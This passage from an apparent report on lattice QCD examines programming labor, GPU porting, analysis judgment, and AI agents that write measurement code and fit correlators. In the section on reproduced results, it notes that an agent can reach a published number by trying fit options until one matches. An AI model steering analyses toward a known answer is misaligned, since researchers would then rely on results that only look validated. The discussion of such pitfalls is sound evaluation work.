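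The best arrangement also depends on the processor. An ordinary processor (CPU) gains speed by applying one instruction to several numbers at once, so the program has to handle grid points in small groups. A GPU runs thousands of threads, and the programmer writes each as if it dealt with a single point. The data can have the same order in memory on both, but the code that works on them has to be written differently.

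Exchanging data between neighboring nodes has become an even tighter limit. A Blue Gene/L node could do about three operations in the time it took to exchange one byte, and a Frontier node can do about 900. A method that suited the older machine would leave Frontier's processors waiting for data most of the time. Programmers therefore switch to methods that communicate less, for example by solving the equations roughly inside each node's block of the grid and using the result to speed up the full solution.

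The chip makers' programming systems are incompatible. Nvidia's is CUDA, AMD's is HIP and Intel's is SYCL. The US Department of Energy bought Nvidia chips for Summit, AMD chips for Frontier and Intel chips for Aurora, so American lattice physicists needed versions of their programs for all three.

Programs need much less rewriting when the new chip is from the same family as the old one. *Machines and exascale computing in LQCD* (Krieg, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2008 test program for the Wilson quark equations. It ran at about 100 gigaflops (billion operations per second) on the Nvidia chip of the time and, with only minor corrections, at about 12,000 on a 2025 Nvidia chip. Porting work therefore comes in bursts, when computing centers move from CPUs to GPUs or from one manufacturer to another.

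### Three programs and the libraries under them

American lattice physicists rely on three large programs, each built around one way of representing quarks. MILC, named after the MILC collaboration, uses staggered quarks. The Columbia Physics System, or CPS, uses domain-wall quarks, and Chroma uses an improved version of Wilson quarks.

These programs rely on several layers of shared software, which USQCD has built since 2001 with grants from a Department of Energy program called SciDAC (Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing). The lowest layers pass messages between nodes and do matrix arithmetic at single grid points. Above them, a layer called QDP++ lets a physicist write an operation on the whole grid in one line, close to ordinary mathematical notation. Specialized libraries solve the quark equations. Joó (2021), in *An application user experience*, says that 99 percent of Chroma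 is written in QDP++, with calls to a library for the solvers. Most of Chroma can therefore stay unchanged when someone rewrites the lower layers for a new chip.

Boyle and colleagues report that lattice QCD code bases have up to 200,000 lines and stay in use for at least ten years, and that nobody has secured the money to maintain them. A single program therefore has to run on two or three generations of machines. Because a port takes several years, work on it has to begin long before the machine arrives.

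A few programmers could be enough when they started early. Mackenzie (2013), in *The USQCD Collaboration*, credits three people, Chulwoo Jung, James Osborn and Andrew Pochinsky, with having fast programs ready when IBM's Blue Gene/P opened at Argonne National Laboratory in 2008. Jung's program also exposed a hardware fault in the machine. Joó (2008) reports in *Continuing Progress on a Lattice QCD Software Infrastructure* that the output of configurations with both staggered and domain-wall quarks then rose dramatically. Starting early also helped because computing centers often give out time generously while they are still testing a machine.

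### From a game card to QUDA

Porting to GPUs took longer. In 2006, Egri, Fodor and colleagues in Budapest, Wuppertal and San Diego showed in *Lattice QCD as a video game* that they could run lattice QCD on graphics cards made for computer games, which cost about $500 each. The cards worked on textures, which are flat arrays of pixels, each holding four numbers for red, green, blue and transparency. The group therefore expressed the calculation as operations on images. They unrolled the four-dimensional grid into a flat one with a pixel for each point. A gluon matrix has 18 numbers, so it took up one pixel in each of five textures, and the two places left over held the address of the neighboring point. They wrote the quark equations as a short program that computed the colors of new pixels.

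The cards could calculate only in single precision, which is too coarse for the final answer. The group got around this by letting the CPU correct the card's result in double precision a few times:

r = b − Ax, then solve Ae = r, then replace x by x + e

A is the matrix of the quark equations, b is the known right-hand side, x is the current solution and r is the residual, the difference between b and Ax. Only r and the final sum need double precision. In one example, a graphics card took 840 single-precision steps with four restarts, compared with 730 double-precision steps on a CPU, but finished about ten times faster. The same method could have doubled the CPU's speed, so the card accounted for a factor of about five.

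Egri and colleagues also reported that writing for the card was more work than writing ordinary C or using a ready-made library such as Chroma, but less than hand-tuning a program for a CPU. There were almost no debugging tools, and each card worked alone. The group expected CUDA, which Nvidia had just introduced, to reduce the time needed.

In 2008, physicists at Boston University began writing a solver in CUDA that grew into a library called QUDA ("QCD on CUDA"). QUDA is designed to move less data from memory. The 18 numbers of a gluon matrix are not independent, so it can store 12 or 8 of them and recompute the rest. It also does most of the solving with 16-bit numbers and corrects the result at higher precision. By the counts above, a double-precision update of one Wilson grid point moves 2,880 bytes, while the same update with 16-bit numbers and 12 per matrix moves roughly 620. The extra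 arithmetic adds little time because the processor would otherwise be waiting for data. *Scaling Lattice QCD beyond 100 GPUs* (2011) reports that even after this tuning, the solvers reached at most 24 percent of a GPU's peak speed.

*Solving Lattice QCD systems of equations using mixed precision solvers on GPUs* (2009) reports that the developers had connected QUDA to Chroma and CPS. The Boston group had concentrated on Wilson-type quarks. Work on staggered quarks sped up in 2009, when Guochun Shi of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois began working with Gottlieb, who was on sabbatical there. In November 2012, Gottlieb's *GPU & MIC for Lattice Field Theory* still described GPUs as more useful for measurements than for generating configurations. Most production jobs on USQCD's clusters used 32 GPUs or fewer. Six years after the first demonstration, generating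 configurations, the part of the calculation that most needs a large machine, was still mainly done on other hardware.

### A small budget and a departure

By Mackenzie's figures for 2013, the software work was worth about as much as USQCD's computer clusters cost. The SciDAC grant brought in about $2.1 million a year and paid for about 12 full-time posts, or roughly $175,000 per post. It covered less than half of the software work, and physicists on their regular salaries did the rest because their collaborations needed it. At the same rate per post, the whole effort was worth more than $4.2 million a year, while USQCD received about $4 million a year for its clusters. The comparison leaves out the national supercomputers, which the Department of Energy paid for separately.

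Blum, Van de Water and colleagues (2013), in *Lattice field theory for the energy and intensity frontiers*, wrote that ordinary theory grants alone could not pay for software posts. They also warned that getting the full speed out of GPUs took considerable expertise. Few people had it, and technology companies wanted the same people.

In 2012, Gottlieb was worried that key QUDA developers were moving to industry. Ron Babich and Kate Clark had gone to Nvidia, where they could still work on the library, but Shi had left NCSA for Google. Meanwhile, MILC physicists at four institutions had applied to both the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation for money to hire postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) to write software. The agencies did not want to split the support for each institution, so the foundation funded Indiana University and NCSA, and the department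 funded Arizona and Utah. According to *USQCD Software Report* (Gottlieb, 2013), the foundation's part of the project started late because Shi left just before the money was assured and Indiana could not hire a postdoc in the first fall.

The delay probably lasted several months to a year, though the slides do not give its length. Shi had gone by November 2012, and both institutions had people in place by October 2013. At NCSA, the new developer had only begun testing the solver on Blue Waters, the center's new supercomputer. At Indiana, the new postdoc, Mathias Wagner, already knew similar programs from work in Bielefeld, and Gottlieb expected Wagner to write a GPU version of a program that adds electromagnetism to the simulations.

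In this case the project had money and access to a large machine but lacked a person to do the work. This was one episode in one collaboration, though, and work on the rest of QUDA continued.

### Porting for three manufacturers

Frontier and Aurora, the first exascale machines in the United States, required a much larger effort. The Department of Energy started its Exascale Computing Project in October 2016, and lattice QCD was one of the applications it supported. Brower, Christ and colleagues (2017) report in *Lattice QCD Application Development within the US DOE Exascale Computing Project* that about fifty lattice physicists were taking part. Several postdocs and laboratory staff members received some salary from the project, and the others received none. All the participants had to manage their work with commercial project-tracking software and fixed deliverables. They remarked that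 this was stricter than they were used to, and that too much of it could hamper creativity.

The goal was to run six benchmark tasks fifty times faster than on Titan or on Mira, a Blue Gene machine at Argonne. The tasks were generating configurations and measuring on them with each of the three main programs. DeTar's *Exascale Computing for Lattice QCD* (2020) lists 22 people and their responsibilities. Three people worked on Chroma, four on CPS, three on MILC and five on QUDA. Another five, one of whom also worked on MILC, were adapting Grid, a newer library that Peter Boyle and others had begun at Edinburgh in 2014 for Intel's CPUs. Three more were testing general-purpose programming tools.

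QUDA was the hardest to port because it called CUDA throughout. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Porting a lattice QCD code-suite to exascale architectures*, an automatic conversion tool could not do the job, so people had to move the Nvidia-specific code behind a common interface by hand. They then wrote a separate version of the code beneath that interface for each manufacturer.

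Joó's 2021 talk names nine people in the group that did this work, five from national laboratories and four from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Because the companies were competitors, the group had rules, including "no dissing other companies or their products!" Some of the difficulties were in AMD's software, which was still young. Functions were missing, one file took four hours to compile, and the compiler turned one correct loop into an infinite one. Storing the gluon matrices in compressed form had worked well on Nvidia chips, but in early double-precision tests on an AMD chip it made the program much slower, and the group did not yet know why.

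By June 2021 Chroma could be built for AMD machines, but tests on more than one GPU had only just begun. Frontier came into service in 2022. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Bringing quantum chromodynamics calculations into the exascale era* (2024) reports that by February 2024 the six tasks were running on Frontier 70 times faster on average than on the older machines. The team was then still optimizing its programs for Aurora, more than seven years after the project began.

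### How much of the gain came from the programmers

Frontier's peak speed is about 60 times Titan's, but its total memory bandwidth is only about 25 times as high. Memory bandwidth is the main limit on the speed of lattice programs, so a perfect port of the old programs might have run about 25 times faster. On that rough estimate, better algorithms and coding contributed the remaining factor of nearly three. Without a port, the old programs could not have used Frontier's GPUs at all, since CUDA programs cannot run on AMD chips.

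The earlier move from Titan to Summit allows a cleaner comparison, because both machines used Nvidia chips and the old setup could run on the new one. Joó and colleagues used Chroma to time one update of the gluon field on a grid of 64³ × 128 points, with the original setup and with an improved one. The improved setup used a faster solver, a better way of stepping the field forward and a new choice of auxiliary quark masses. The table gives the running times multiplied by the number of GPUs.

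| | Titan | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 1,139 GPU-hours | 67 GPU-hours |
| Improved setup | 139 GPU-hours | 16 GPU-hours |

The new machine alone cut the GPU-hours by a factor of 17, the improved setup alone by a factor of 8, and the two together by a factor of 73. Some of the hardware gain comes from using far fewer GPUs on Summit, which reduced the share of time each spent communicating. Even so, the machine contributed more than the software here. The programs had to be ported to gain anything from a new machine only when the manufacturer changed.

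### The present state

The current round of SciDAC grants, which covers 2023 to 2027, pays for work on algorithms as well as ports. Boyle's *Multiscale Lattice Gauge Theory Algorithms and Software for Exascale hardware* describes a solver for domain-wall quarks that uses multigrid, which handles the slowly varying part of the solution on a coarser grid, where it takes far fewer steps. The solver handles the quark equations for twelve starting points at once. On 18 Frontier nodes, it took 1,017 seconds for all twelve, while the older solver took 770 seconds for one, so the new solver was 9.1 times faster per solution.

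Part of the gain comes from units that chip makers added to GPUs for machine learning. These units multiply large matrices very quickly, but the gluon matrices have only three rows and columns, and in 2022 Boyle and colleagues called the units difficult to use for that reason. The coarse-grid part of the new solver uses much larger matrices, and the units made its main routines about 30 times faster.

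Lattice QCD programs will probably need more rewriting. Krieg and colleagues show that chip makers now design mainly for AI, which can use very low precision. Nvidia's B200 chip does 40 trillion double-precision operations per second, while its successor, the B300, does only 1.2 trillion. In 4-bit arithmetic, the speed rose from 9,000 to 15,000 trillion operations per second. A 4-bit number has only about 16 possible values, far too few for lattice QCD on its own. Programmers may be able to build double-precision arithmetic out of many 8-bit operations, which in one demonstration gave two to three times as many operations per watt as the chip's own double precision. The planned American machines will also use chips from different manufacturers, AMD at Oak Ridge and Nvidia at the national computing center in Berkeley.

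### Whether a few programmers are enough

One port can serve many physicists, so there is a good case that lattice QCD needs only a few good programmers and that their labor is not much of a limit. By 2016 groups in the United States, Europe and India were using QUDA in production, according to *Accelerating Lattice QCD Multigrid on GPUs Using Fine-Grained Parallelization* (2016). Nine people moved QUDA to AMD chips, which helped users of MILC, CPS and Chroma. Grid runs from a single source on chips from all three manufacturers at more than 10 teraflops per node, and MILC and CPS can call it too. USQCD had about 150 members in 2013, so the grant paid for one full-time software post for every 12 or 13 of them.

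Sharing code has limits. A library that speeds up only the solver leaves the rest of the program slow, as Winter found in 2011. Chroma therefore also needed a GPU version of QDP++, and Joó credits one person, Frank Winter, with that work for AMD chips. Different kinds of quark also need different algorithms. By 2022, multigrid had given a roughly tenfold gain for Wilson quarks. Boyle and colleagues still described achieving similar gains for staggered and domain-wall quarks as a research problem that year.

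Some groups could not use the shared code or did not want to. *Staggered fermions simulations on GPUs* (2010) describes a program written from scratch to run the whole simulation on the GPU, which the group found simpler than adapting existing packages. *Lattice QCD based on OpenCL* (2012) noted that nearly all the field's GPU software since the first experiments depended on CUDA and therefore on Nvidia, so anyone with AMD cards had to write their own. Because of this duplicated work, there were more programmers than the staff of the main libraries suggests.

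A delay in a library does more harm when more physicists depend on it. Oak Ridge installed Titan in 2012, Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022, so a machine has four to six years before a much faster one replaces it. If a port is a year late, everyone who uses the library loses a sixth to a quarter of that time. A small staff also has nobody to spare, which is why the departure of one developer could hold up a project at two institutions. One more expert programmer in 2012 would probably have helped MILC's GPU work more than additional GPUs would have.

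It is less clear that more programmers would have sped up the field as a whole. The teams were ready for Blue Gene/P in 2008, and by 2013 they had fast programs for Titan and the next Blue Gene. Part of the exascale work had to wait for the chip makers. In 2020 the developers of Grid were delaying their Intel version until Intel's software matured, and in 2021 Joó's group depended on AMD to fix its compiler. More lattice programmers could not have sped up either company's work much. Nvidia employed several of the most important developers, so the field got part of its labor free as long as Nvidia had an interest in lattice QCD.

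The shared libraries cover the solvers and the generation of configurations, which are nearly the same for every group. They help much less with measurements, because each group studies different particles and decays and has to write much of the code itself or, since 2026, have an AI agent write it.

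## Measurement code and data analysis

A stored ensemble contains only gluon fields. To get a mass or a decay rate from it, physicists must choose what to compute, write a program that computes it on every configuration, run the program and fit the output. Only the run takes much machine time. In 2026 several groups assigned parts of the other steps to AI agents, and their results give a first idea of how much labor this stage takes and how much of it an agent can do.

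### Operators, contractions and debugging

The work starts with an operator, a combination of quark fields that creates the particle from empty space. Any operator with the right charge, spin and symmetry will create the particle, but it will also create heavier states with the same properties. Physicists look for an operator that creates mostly the particle they want, often by spreading each quark over a region about as large as the particle. They have to tune the width of that region for each ensemble.

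Next they derive the contractions. For a proton, the two ways of pairing its identical up quarks give a correlator with two terms:

C(t) = Σ (color and spin factors) × D × [U₁₁U₂₂ − U₁₂U₂₁]

Here D is the down quark's propagator, and Uᵢⱼ is the propagator from up quark i at the start to up quark j at the end. The minus sign appears because exchanging two identical quarks reverses the sign. By the factorial rule, the number of terms is 2 for a proton, 36 for a deuteron and 4! × 5! = 2,880 for a triton, a nucleus of one proton and two neutrons.

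A program with a mistake in one term usually still runs and produces a smooth correlator for the wrong quantity. Some standard checks also miss such mistakes. For example, physicists can check that a random gauge transformation of a configuration leaves the correlator unchanged. But each of the proton's two terms passes this test by itself, so a program that wrongly puts a plus sign between them passes too. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *LQCDMASTER*, estimate that an expert needs hours to days for each new quantity, with three to five rounds of debugging, before trusting the code on a supercomputer.

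### Why a fit needs judgment

Suppose that only two energy states contribute to a correlator, the particle itself with energy E₀ and one heavier state with energy E₀ + Δ. The rate at which the correlator falls, which physicists call the effective mass, is then

M(t) = E₀ + Δ × w/(1 + w), with w = r exp(−Δt)

where r says how strongly the operator creates the heavier state compared with the particle. At late times w vanishes and M(t) levels off at E₀, so the analyst would like to read the mass from this plateau. For a proton at rest, however, the noise grows relative to the signal by a factor of about 40 for every femtometer of time. The analyst has to use earlier data, where the heavier state still contributes.

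The table shows two fits to an invented set of proton data. Fit A has a mass of 940 MeV, a gap Δ of 500 MeV and r = 0.8. Fit B has a mass of 920 MeV, a gap of 300 MeV and r = 1. The last column assumes a statistical error of 4 MeV at 0.7 femtometers and the usual growth of noise for a proton.

| Time (femtometers) | M(t) in fit A (MeV) | M(t) in fit B (MeV) | Statistical error (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
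| 0.5 | 1,032 | 1,016 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 997 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 978 | 981 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 963 | 967 | 18 |
| 1.3 | 954 | 957 | 38 |

From 0.7 femtometers onward, the two curves differ by less than the error at every point, although their masses differ by 20 MeV, or 2 percent. They differ by more than the error only at 0.5 femtometers. If the data follow fit A, an analyst who includes that point will reject fit B. But a third state may still contribute at such an early time, and a version of fit B with a third state could pass through that point too. The mass therefore depends on whether the analyst includes the early point and how many states the analyst allows.

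More machine time would help only slowly, because reducing the error at 0.7 femtometers from 4 MeV to 1 MeV takes 16 times as many samples. The two curves would then differ by about three times the error at that point. A better operator, which creates less of the heavier state, can help more. The RBC and UKQCD collaborations resolved most of their pion-scattering discrepancy by adding operators rather than samples.

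The same ambiguity appears in real data. *The Momentum Fraction, Helicity and Transversity Isovector Moments of Nucleons* (2026) describes four-state fits to nucleon correlators on thirteen ensembles. Theory predicts states made of a nucleon and a moving pion, but fits that did not assume these states did not reveal them. Many combinations of the eight fit parameters fitted the data about equally well, forming a "large flat region" in parameter space. The analysts therefore also ran fits with the energy of the first excited state set close to the predicted value.

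Quantities such as the neutron's axial coupling need a three-point correlator. The program creates the particle at time 0, lets a current strike it at time τ and removes it at time t:

C₃(t, τ) = Σ AₘAₙ ⟨m|O|n⟩ exp(−Eₘ(t − τ)) exp(−Eₙτ)

The physicist wants only ⟨0|O|0⟩, the current's effect on the particle itself. With two states there are three different terms to determine, and with four there are ten. The analyst must also choose which values of t and τ to use.

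Physicists can reduce the judgment involved, but this takes extra labor or machine time. *Resonant scattering in two-flavored Sp(4) lattice gauge theories* (2026) uses fits with many exponentials, which can include almost all the time steps. The analyst doesn't have to choose where the fit starts, but must state in advance roughly what energies to expect. For *Highly improved staggered quarks on anisotropic lattices* (2026), two authors independently did all the fits in the main tables, using different software. This takes more of the analysts' time, but it can catch programming errors as well as differences in judgment.

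Testing the assumptions takes a lot of data. *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of multi-hadron systems* (2026) used 216 starting points at each of six times, or 1,296 per configuration, on a fairly small grid with a pion mass of about 800 MeV. Noise grows more slowly at that mass than at the real pion mass of about 135 MeV.

### Ensembles that nobody has fully analyzed

If analysis takes so much labor, we would expect some finished simulations to wait for analysts. In *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Jinchen He writes that the field's data include ensembles "generated but not fully analyzed or not publicly disseminated". He has worked with several lattice collaborations, so he is in a position to know. But he makes the remark in passing, in a proposal for tests of AI systems,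 and gives no numbers or reasons.

The clearest case of a lag is in *The Spectrum and Scale Setting on 2+1-flavor NME Lattices* (2026). In January 2026 the collaboration had determined the grid spacings and particle masses on 11 ensembles but was still analyzing the three-point correlators that give the nucleon's couplings. It wrote that it also needed a much larger set of ensembles to control the extrapolation to zero spacing and the physical quark masses, and that it planned to add more. A collaboration can thus have data waiting for analysis and still need more machine time.

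"Not fully analyzed" could also describe almost any ensemble. In *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities*, Aarts, Bali and colleagues (2026) write that ensembles retain or even gain value for more than a decade because physicists keep applying new methods to them and measuring new quantities. An old ensemble with unused potential may therefore simply still be useful.

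A lack of computer time may also delay the analysis of an ensemble, because each new measurement can need many new propagators. *Machine learning for lattice QCD* (Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calculations where the main difficulty is producing samples, those where it is the noise in a fixed number of samples, and those where samples are plentiful but the measurement takes too much computing. The paper describes machine-learning methods for all three cases, but as of late 2025 none was the standard choice in large calculations.

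Analysis also depends on access to ensembles. If a collaboration keeps an ensemble to itself, only its own members can analyze it, even if analysts elsewhere have time. At the 2024 lattice conference, representatives of 16 collaborations described their simulation programs and their plans for storing and publishing ensembles, according to *Lattice gauge ensembles and data management* (2025).

The best evidence of a labor shortage would be a store of correlators that nobody had fitted, since fitting them takes almost no machine time. The remark by He refers to collections of correlator data, so it is some evidence of a shortage. But without a count of unfitted correlators and how long they have waited, it shows only that analysis sometimes lags behind simulation, not that a lack of people is usually the reason.

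### An agent that writes measurement code

Gao and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built the agent LQCDMaster to turn a request in ordinary language into a working measurement program. A typical request is for the two-point correlator of a pion, with a given operator and starting point. The agent first writes a plan, which is criticized in a separate step and which a physicist can correct. It then writes and tests a Python program that uses the GPU library QUDA. Notes by lattice experts guide both stages.

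The language model calls an ordinary program to derive the contractions. The program lists the pairings, works out their signs and returns formulas for the agent to insert into its code. The designers chose this arrangement because a single wrong index can produce code that runs but measures the wrong quantity.

They tested the system in July 2026 on 70 tasks for which physicists had written reference programs by hand. All the tasks used the same ensemble, on a lattice of 24³ × 72 points. The agent's numbers counted as a match if they agreed with the reference to about 10⁻¹², the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The times in the table are for a single task.

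| Measurement | Tasks | Matched | Sign mismatch | Failed | Expert's time | Agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point, quarks at the same place | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 hours | 4.0 minutes |
| Two-point, quarks some distance apart | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Closed loops of gluon links | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 3.5 minutes |
| Three-point, mesons | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 hours | 6.2 minutes |
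| Three-point, baryons (three quarks) | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 hours | 10.9 minutes |
| All | 70 | 63 | 3 | 4 | | |

At these rates, experts would have needed about 264 hours, or more than six working weeks, for the whole set, and the agent about seven hours. The experts' times are round numbers, so they are probably estimates. Even if they are double the true times, the agent was much faster.

The three sign mismatches were a matter of convention, and reversing the sign of the whole correlator fixed each of them. The four failures are more serious because those programs ran normally and passed the automatic checks, and only the comparison with the reference programs exposed the errors. A physicist measuring something new has no reference program, so someone still has to find an independent way to check the result, and the minutes the agent took don't include that work. Lundstrum's AI matching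 calculations also depended on independent checks.

The failures depended on the language model. When Gao and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used in the main test, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and changed nothing else, 56 tasks matched, 3 had sign mismatches and 11 failed. DeepSeek's model did better on baryon three-point correlators (13 of 15 correct) but much worse on the meson ones (7 of 13), mostly because it assigned the wrong kinds of quark. Physicists might therefore catch many errors by having two models write the same program and comparing the numbers, although this would not reveal a mistake in the contraction tool that both models use.

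Gao and colleagues also gave the 20 simplest tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, along with the documentation for the Python interface to QUDA. Without the expert notes and the contraction tool, it did not produce a program that ran for any of them. Gao and colleagues conclude that an agent needs specialist knowledge built into it. But a single problem, such as one in setting up the library, could also have caused all 20 failures. General agents have done well with an expert in charge. For example, *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software* (2026) describes qc, a lattice program that an expert wrote with Claude Code and tested against established libraries.

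### Whether coding effort decides what gets computed

Gao and colleagues argue that the effort of coding also affects which quantities physicists study. Trying an unusual operator may be simple in principle but take days of programming, so people tend to compute the conventional ones. Gao and colleagues call this "exploration bias".

As an example, Gao and colleagues used the agent to study how a quark and an antiquark share a meson's momentum. The calculation joins the two with a chain of gluon links, which physicists normally run straight along one axis of the grid. They ran it diagonally, which they believe nobody had done before. The idea came from the physicists, and the agent wrote the code within minutes. The physicists checked the result against a separately written program, so this case still involved a second implementation.

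One example cannot show how common the bias is, and physicists may have skipped the diagonal version because they expected to learn little from it. But the argument is plausible where a variation can reuse existing propagators, because the extra machine time is then small and programming is most of the effort. If a new quantity needs new propagators, the physicist still has to obtain computer time, however quickly the agent writes the code.

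### What faster coding does for a whole project

The formula for partial speedups shows how much these gains could matter. Suppose coding takes 20 percent of a project and an agent does it 44 times faster, as Gao and colleagues found for baryon three-point correlators:

S = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/44) ≈ 1.24

A project that used to take a year would finish about ten weeks sooner. Infinitely fast coding would raise the overall speedup S only to 1.25. Adding an hour of human checking to each program cuts the 44-fold gain in coding speed to about sevenfold but lowers S only to 1.21. The share of the project spent on coding matters far more than the agent's exact speed.

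| Share of the project spent on coding | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.96 |
| 80% | 4.6 |

The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and the real share must vary a lot. It should be small for a collaboration that spends years generating ensembles, and much larger for a student who measures one new quantity on an existing ensemble.

The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If coding becomes easy, physicists may measure more quantities instead of finishing sooner. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) proposes judging agents by how many more analyses, and how much more complex ones, a small group can complete in a fixed amount of its own time. In lattice QCD, more measurements usually need more propagators. Gao and colleagues note that their agent does not change the computing needed for propagators, so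 machine time would limit such a group sooner.

### An agent with limited freedom to choose

*LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the later stages of calculating how the quarks in a fast-moving particle share its momentum. The exact definition of this distribution involves quark fields along the path of a light ray, which a simulation in imaginary time cannot reach. With large-momentum effective theory, or LaMET, physicists instead simulate a particle with a large momentum and measure a similar quantity at a single moment. They then fit the correlators, renormalize the results, apply a Fourier transform, and use a matching calculation to convert the result to the distribution they want. Finally, they extrapolate to zero lattice spacing and infinite momentum.

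The agent, released in September 2026, uses ordinary programs for all the arithmetic and calls the language model only where the data leave a choice open, such as the time window for a fit. The programs check that the model's answer meets set requirements, and they reject a fit if a correct model would fit that badly less than 5 percent of the time. If every candidate fails, the program requests new ones a limited number of times, then keeps the best fit and records a warning. A physicist can read the whole exchange with the language model afterward.

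He and colleagues repeated four published analyses. Two concerned the momentum of quarks in a pion and defined the operator in different ways. The other two concerned how the quark and antiquark share the momentum of a pion and of a kaon, and each used three grid spacings and three momenta. All four results were consistent with the published ones.

The kaon analysis shows that a result can agree with the published one even when the fits behind it are poor. χ² per degree of freedom, a common measure of fit quality, should be about 1. All nine of the pion's correlator fits passed the quality test, but eight of the nine kaon fits failed it, with a median of 3.54. The poor fits then affected the extrapolation, where χ² per degree of freedom was above 5 at two of the three points He and colleagues quote. The final curve still agreed with the published result within its errors over most of the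 range. The program recorded the failures, so a physicist who reads the reports would know not to rely on the kaon result.

The agent also had few choices to make in some of these tests. The people who set up the analysis had supplied only one time window for each of the eight failed kaon fits, and had fixed the windows for one of the two pion-momentum analyses.

An automatic consistency check raised nine errors in the kaon analysis, all because the analysis had used a renormalization factor measured on a pion. Using that factor was correct, since it depends on the operator and not on the particle, but a person had to know this to dismiss the errors. He et al. describe their tests as validating "the execution of expert-specified workflows". They have not yet compared the agent with human analysts or tested how much its choices vary between runs.

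### From months to hours

In *Automated Extraction of Collins-Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD*, Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave their agent more freedom. The Collins-Soper kernel describes how the sideways motion of quarks inside a proton appears to change with the energy of a collision. Physicists need it to combine data from experiments at different energies. The signal gets lost in noise when the quark fields are far apart, and the analysis involves many fits and several extrapolations.

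Tan and colleagues' agent, PhysMaster, started from existing correlators. One part did the derivations and wrote and ran the code. Another assigned tasks and scored the results, and a search procedure used the scores to decide which approaches to continue. The agent chose the fit ranges, renormalized the data, extended the noisy part with an assumed formula, and extracted the kernel. They report that this took a few hours instead of months, and that the result agreed with earlier lattice calculations within the errors.

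Conventional work on this kernel involves many people. *Lattice QCD determination of the Collins-Soper kernel* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) has 15 authors. If data analysis takes 30 percent of a project and coding takes 20 percent, making both 44 times faster would make the whole project about twice as fast and leave the simulations as the main limit. PhysMaster does not generate the data, and Tan and colleagues name adding this step as the most important extension.

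The agreement with earlier results is weaker evidence than it seems, because before starting, the agent built a library that included the earlier lattice results and predictions from perturbation theory. The part that scored its attempts used this library, and the final check compared the kernel with the same two sources. For distances below 0.3 femtometers, the fit also used perturbation theory as a constraint, so the agreement there is partly built in. The smoother behavior at large distances comes from the assumed formula, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge makes the result depend on a model.

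### What a reproduced result is worth

Reproducing a known result is strong evidence that a program computes correlators correctly, because two programs that agree to 10⁻¹² almost certainly compute the same thing. It is much weaker evidence that a fit is correct, because very different fits can give answers that agree within their errors. An agent can also reach a published number by trying fit options until one comes close, even if nobody told it to.

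The published number may also be wrong, as the 2015 pion-scattering result was. A test that used that value as the correct answer would have given a lower score to an agent that found the second two-pion state.

Better tests hide the answer from the agent. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* recommends using published studies, as long as the agent cannot see the numerical results while it works. A well-known result may be in a language model's training data, though, so unpublished or synthetic data are safer. Physicists can generate correlators from energies they choose, add realistic noise, and check whether the agent recovers the energies and whether its error bars are wide enough. He's dissertation suggests making such tests harder by varying the noise and the contribution of heavier states.

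Correlators that no one has analyzed would allow a fairer comparison between an agent and people. A group could give them to an agent and to its own analysts, and have both commit to a result before seeing the other's. This would also measure how many hours the agent saves an analyst, after subtracting the time spent checking its work.

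## How collaborations divide the work and keep their people

An ensemble gets only as much analysis as the people with access to it have time for, so a collaboration's rules on sharing affect how much physics comes out of its simulations. MILC makes ensembles and lets anyone use them. HPQCD develops new methods and has tested many of them on MILC's ensembles. RBC/UKQCD does most of the work on its main calculations itself, from the theory to the final fit.

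### A public library of gluon fields

*Full nonperturbative QCD simulations with 2+1 flavors of improved staggered quarks* (Bazavov, Toussaint and colleagues, 2009) describes the library that MILC had built over ten years. By December 2008 it held 42 ensembles at six grid spacings, from about 0.18 to 0.045 femtometers, with about 31,600 stored configurations. MILC varied the spacing and the quark masses systematically and kept the boxes large, so other physicists could extrapolate to the real world without running a simulation. Outside groups used the library to study the strength of the strong force, the mass of the charm quark, the scattering of pions and the structure of the proton.

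*High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* (Davies, Follana and colleagues, 2003), a joint paper by 26 physicists at 14 institutions, shows how collaborations divide the work. It compared lattice results with nine measured quantities. MILC supplied the gluon configurations and the raw data for pions and kaons, and HPQCD supplied the propagators for heavy quarks. The group adjusted the quark masses and the strength of the force to match five other measurements, which left no parameters to tune. Results without quark loops differed from experiment by as much as 10 to 15 percent. With quark loops, all nine agreed with experiment within errors of 3 percent or less.

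Two years later, physicists from HPQCD, UKQCD and Fermilab used MILC ensembles to predict the mass of the B_c meson, which contains a bottom quark and a charm quark. They used NRQCD for the slow bottom quark and a formulation developed at Fermilab for the faster charm quark, so each group's specialty covered one of the two quarks. They predicted 6,304 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 12 MeV downward and 22 MeV upward. Shortly afterward the CDF experiment at Fermilab measured 6,287 ± 5 MeV.

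HPQCD also used the library to test its own new quark formulation, HISQ. A simulation can use one formulation for the quarks that make up a particle and another for the quark loops, called the sea. HPQCD physicists put HISQ quarks on MILC's existing ensembles, whose sea used an older staggered formulation called asqtad, and found that the differences between the surplus copies of the pion shrank. Physicists could therefore judge HISQ before anyone had used machine time to generate a full set of HISQ ensembles. MILC then generated some, and Bazavov and colleagues found that the differences were 2.5 to 3 times smaller than with asqtad.

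### How much sharing saves

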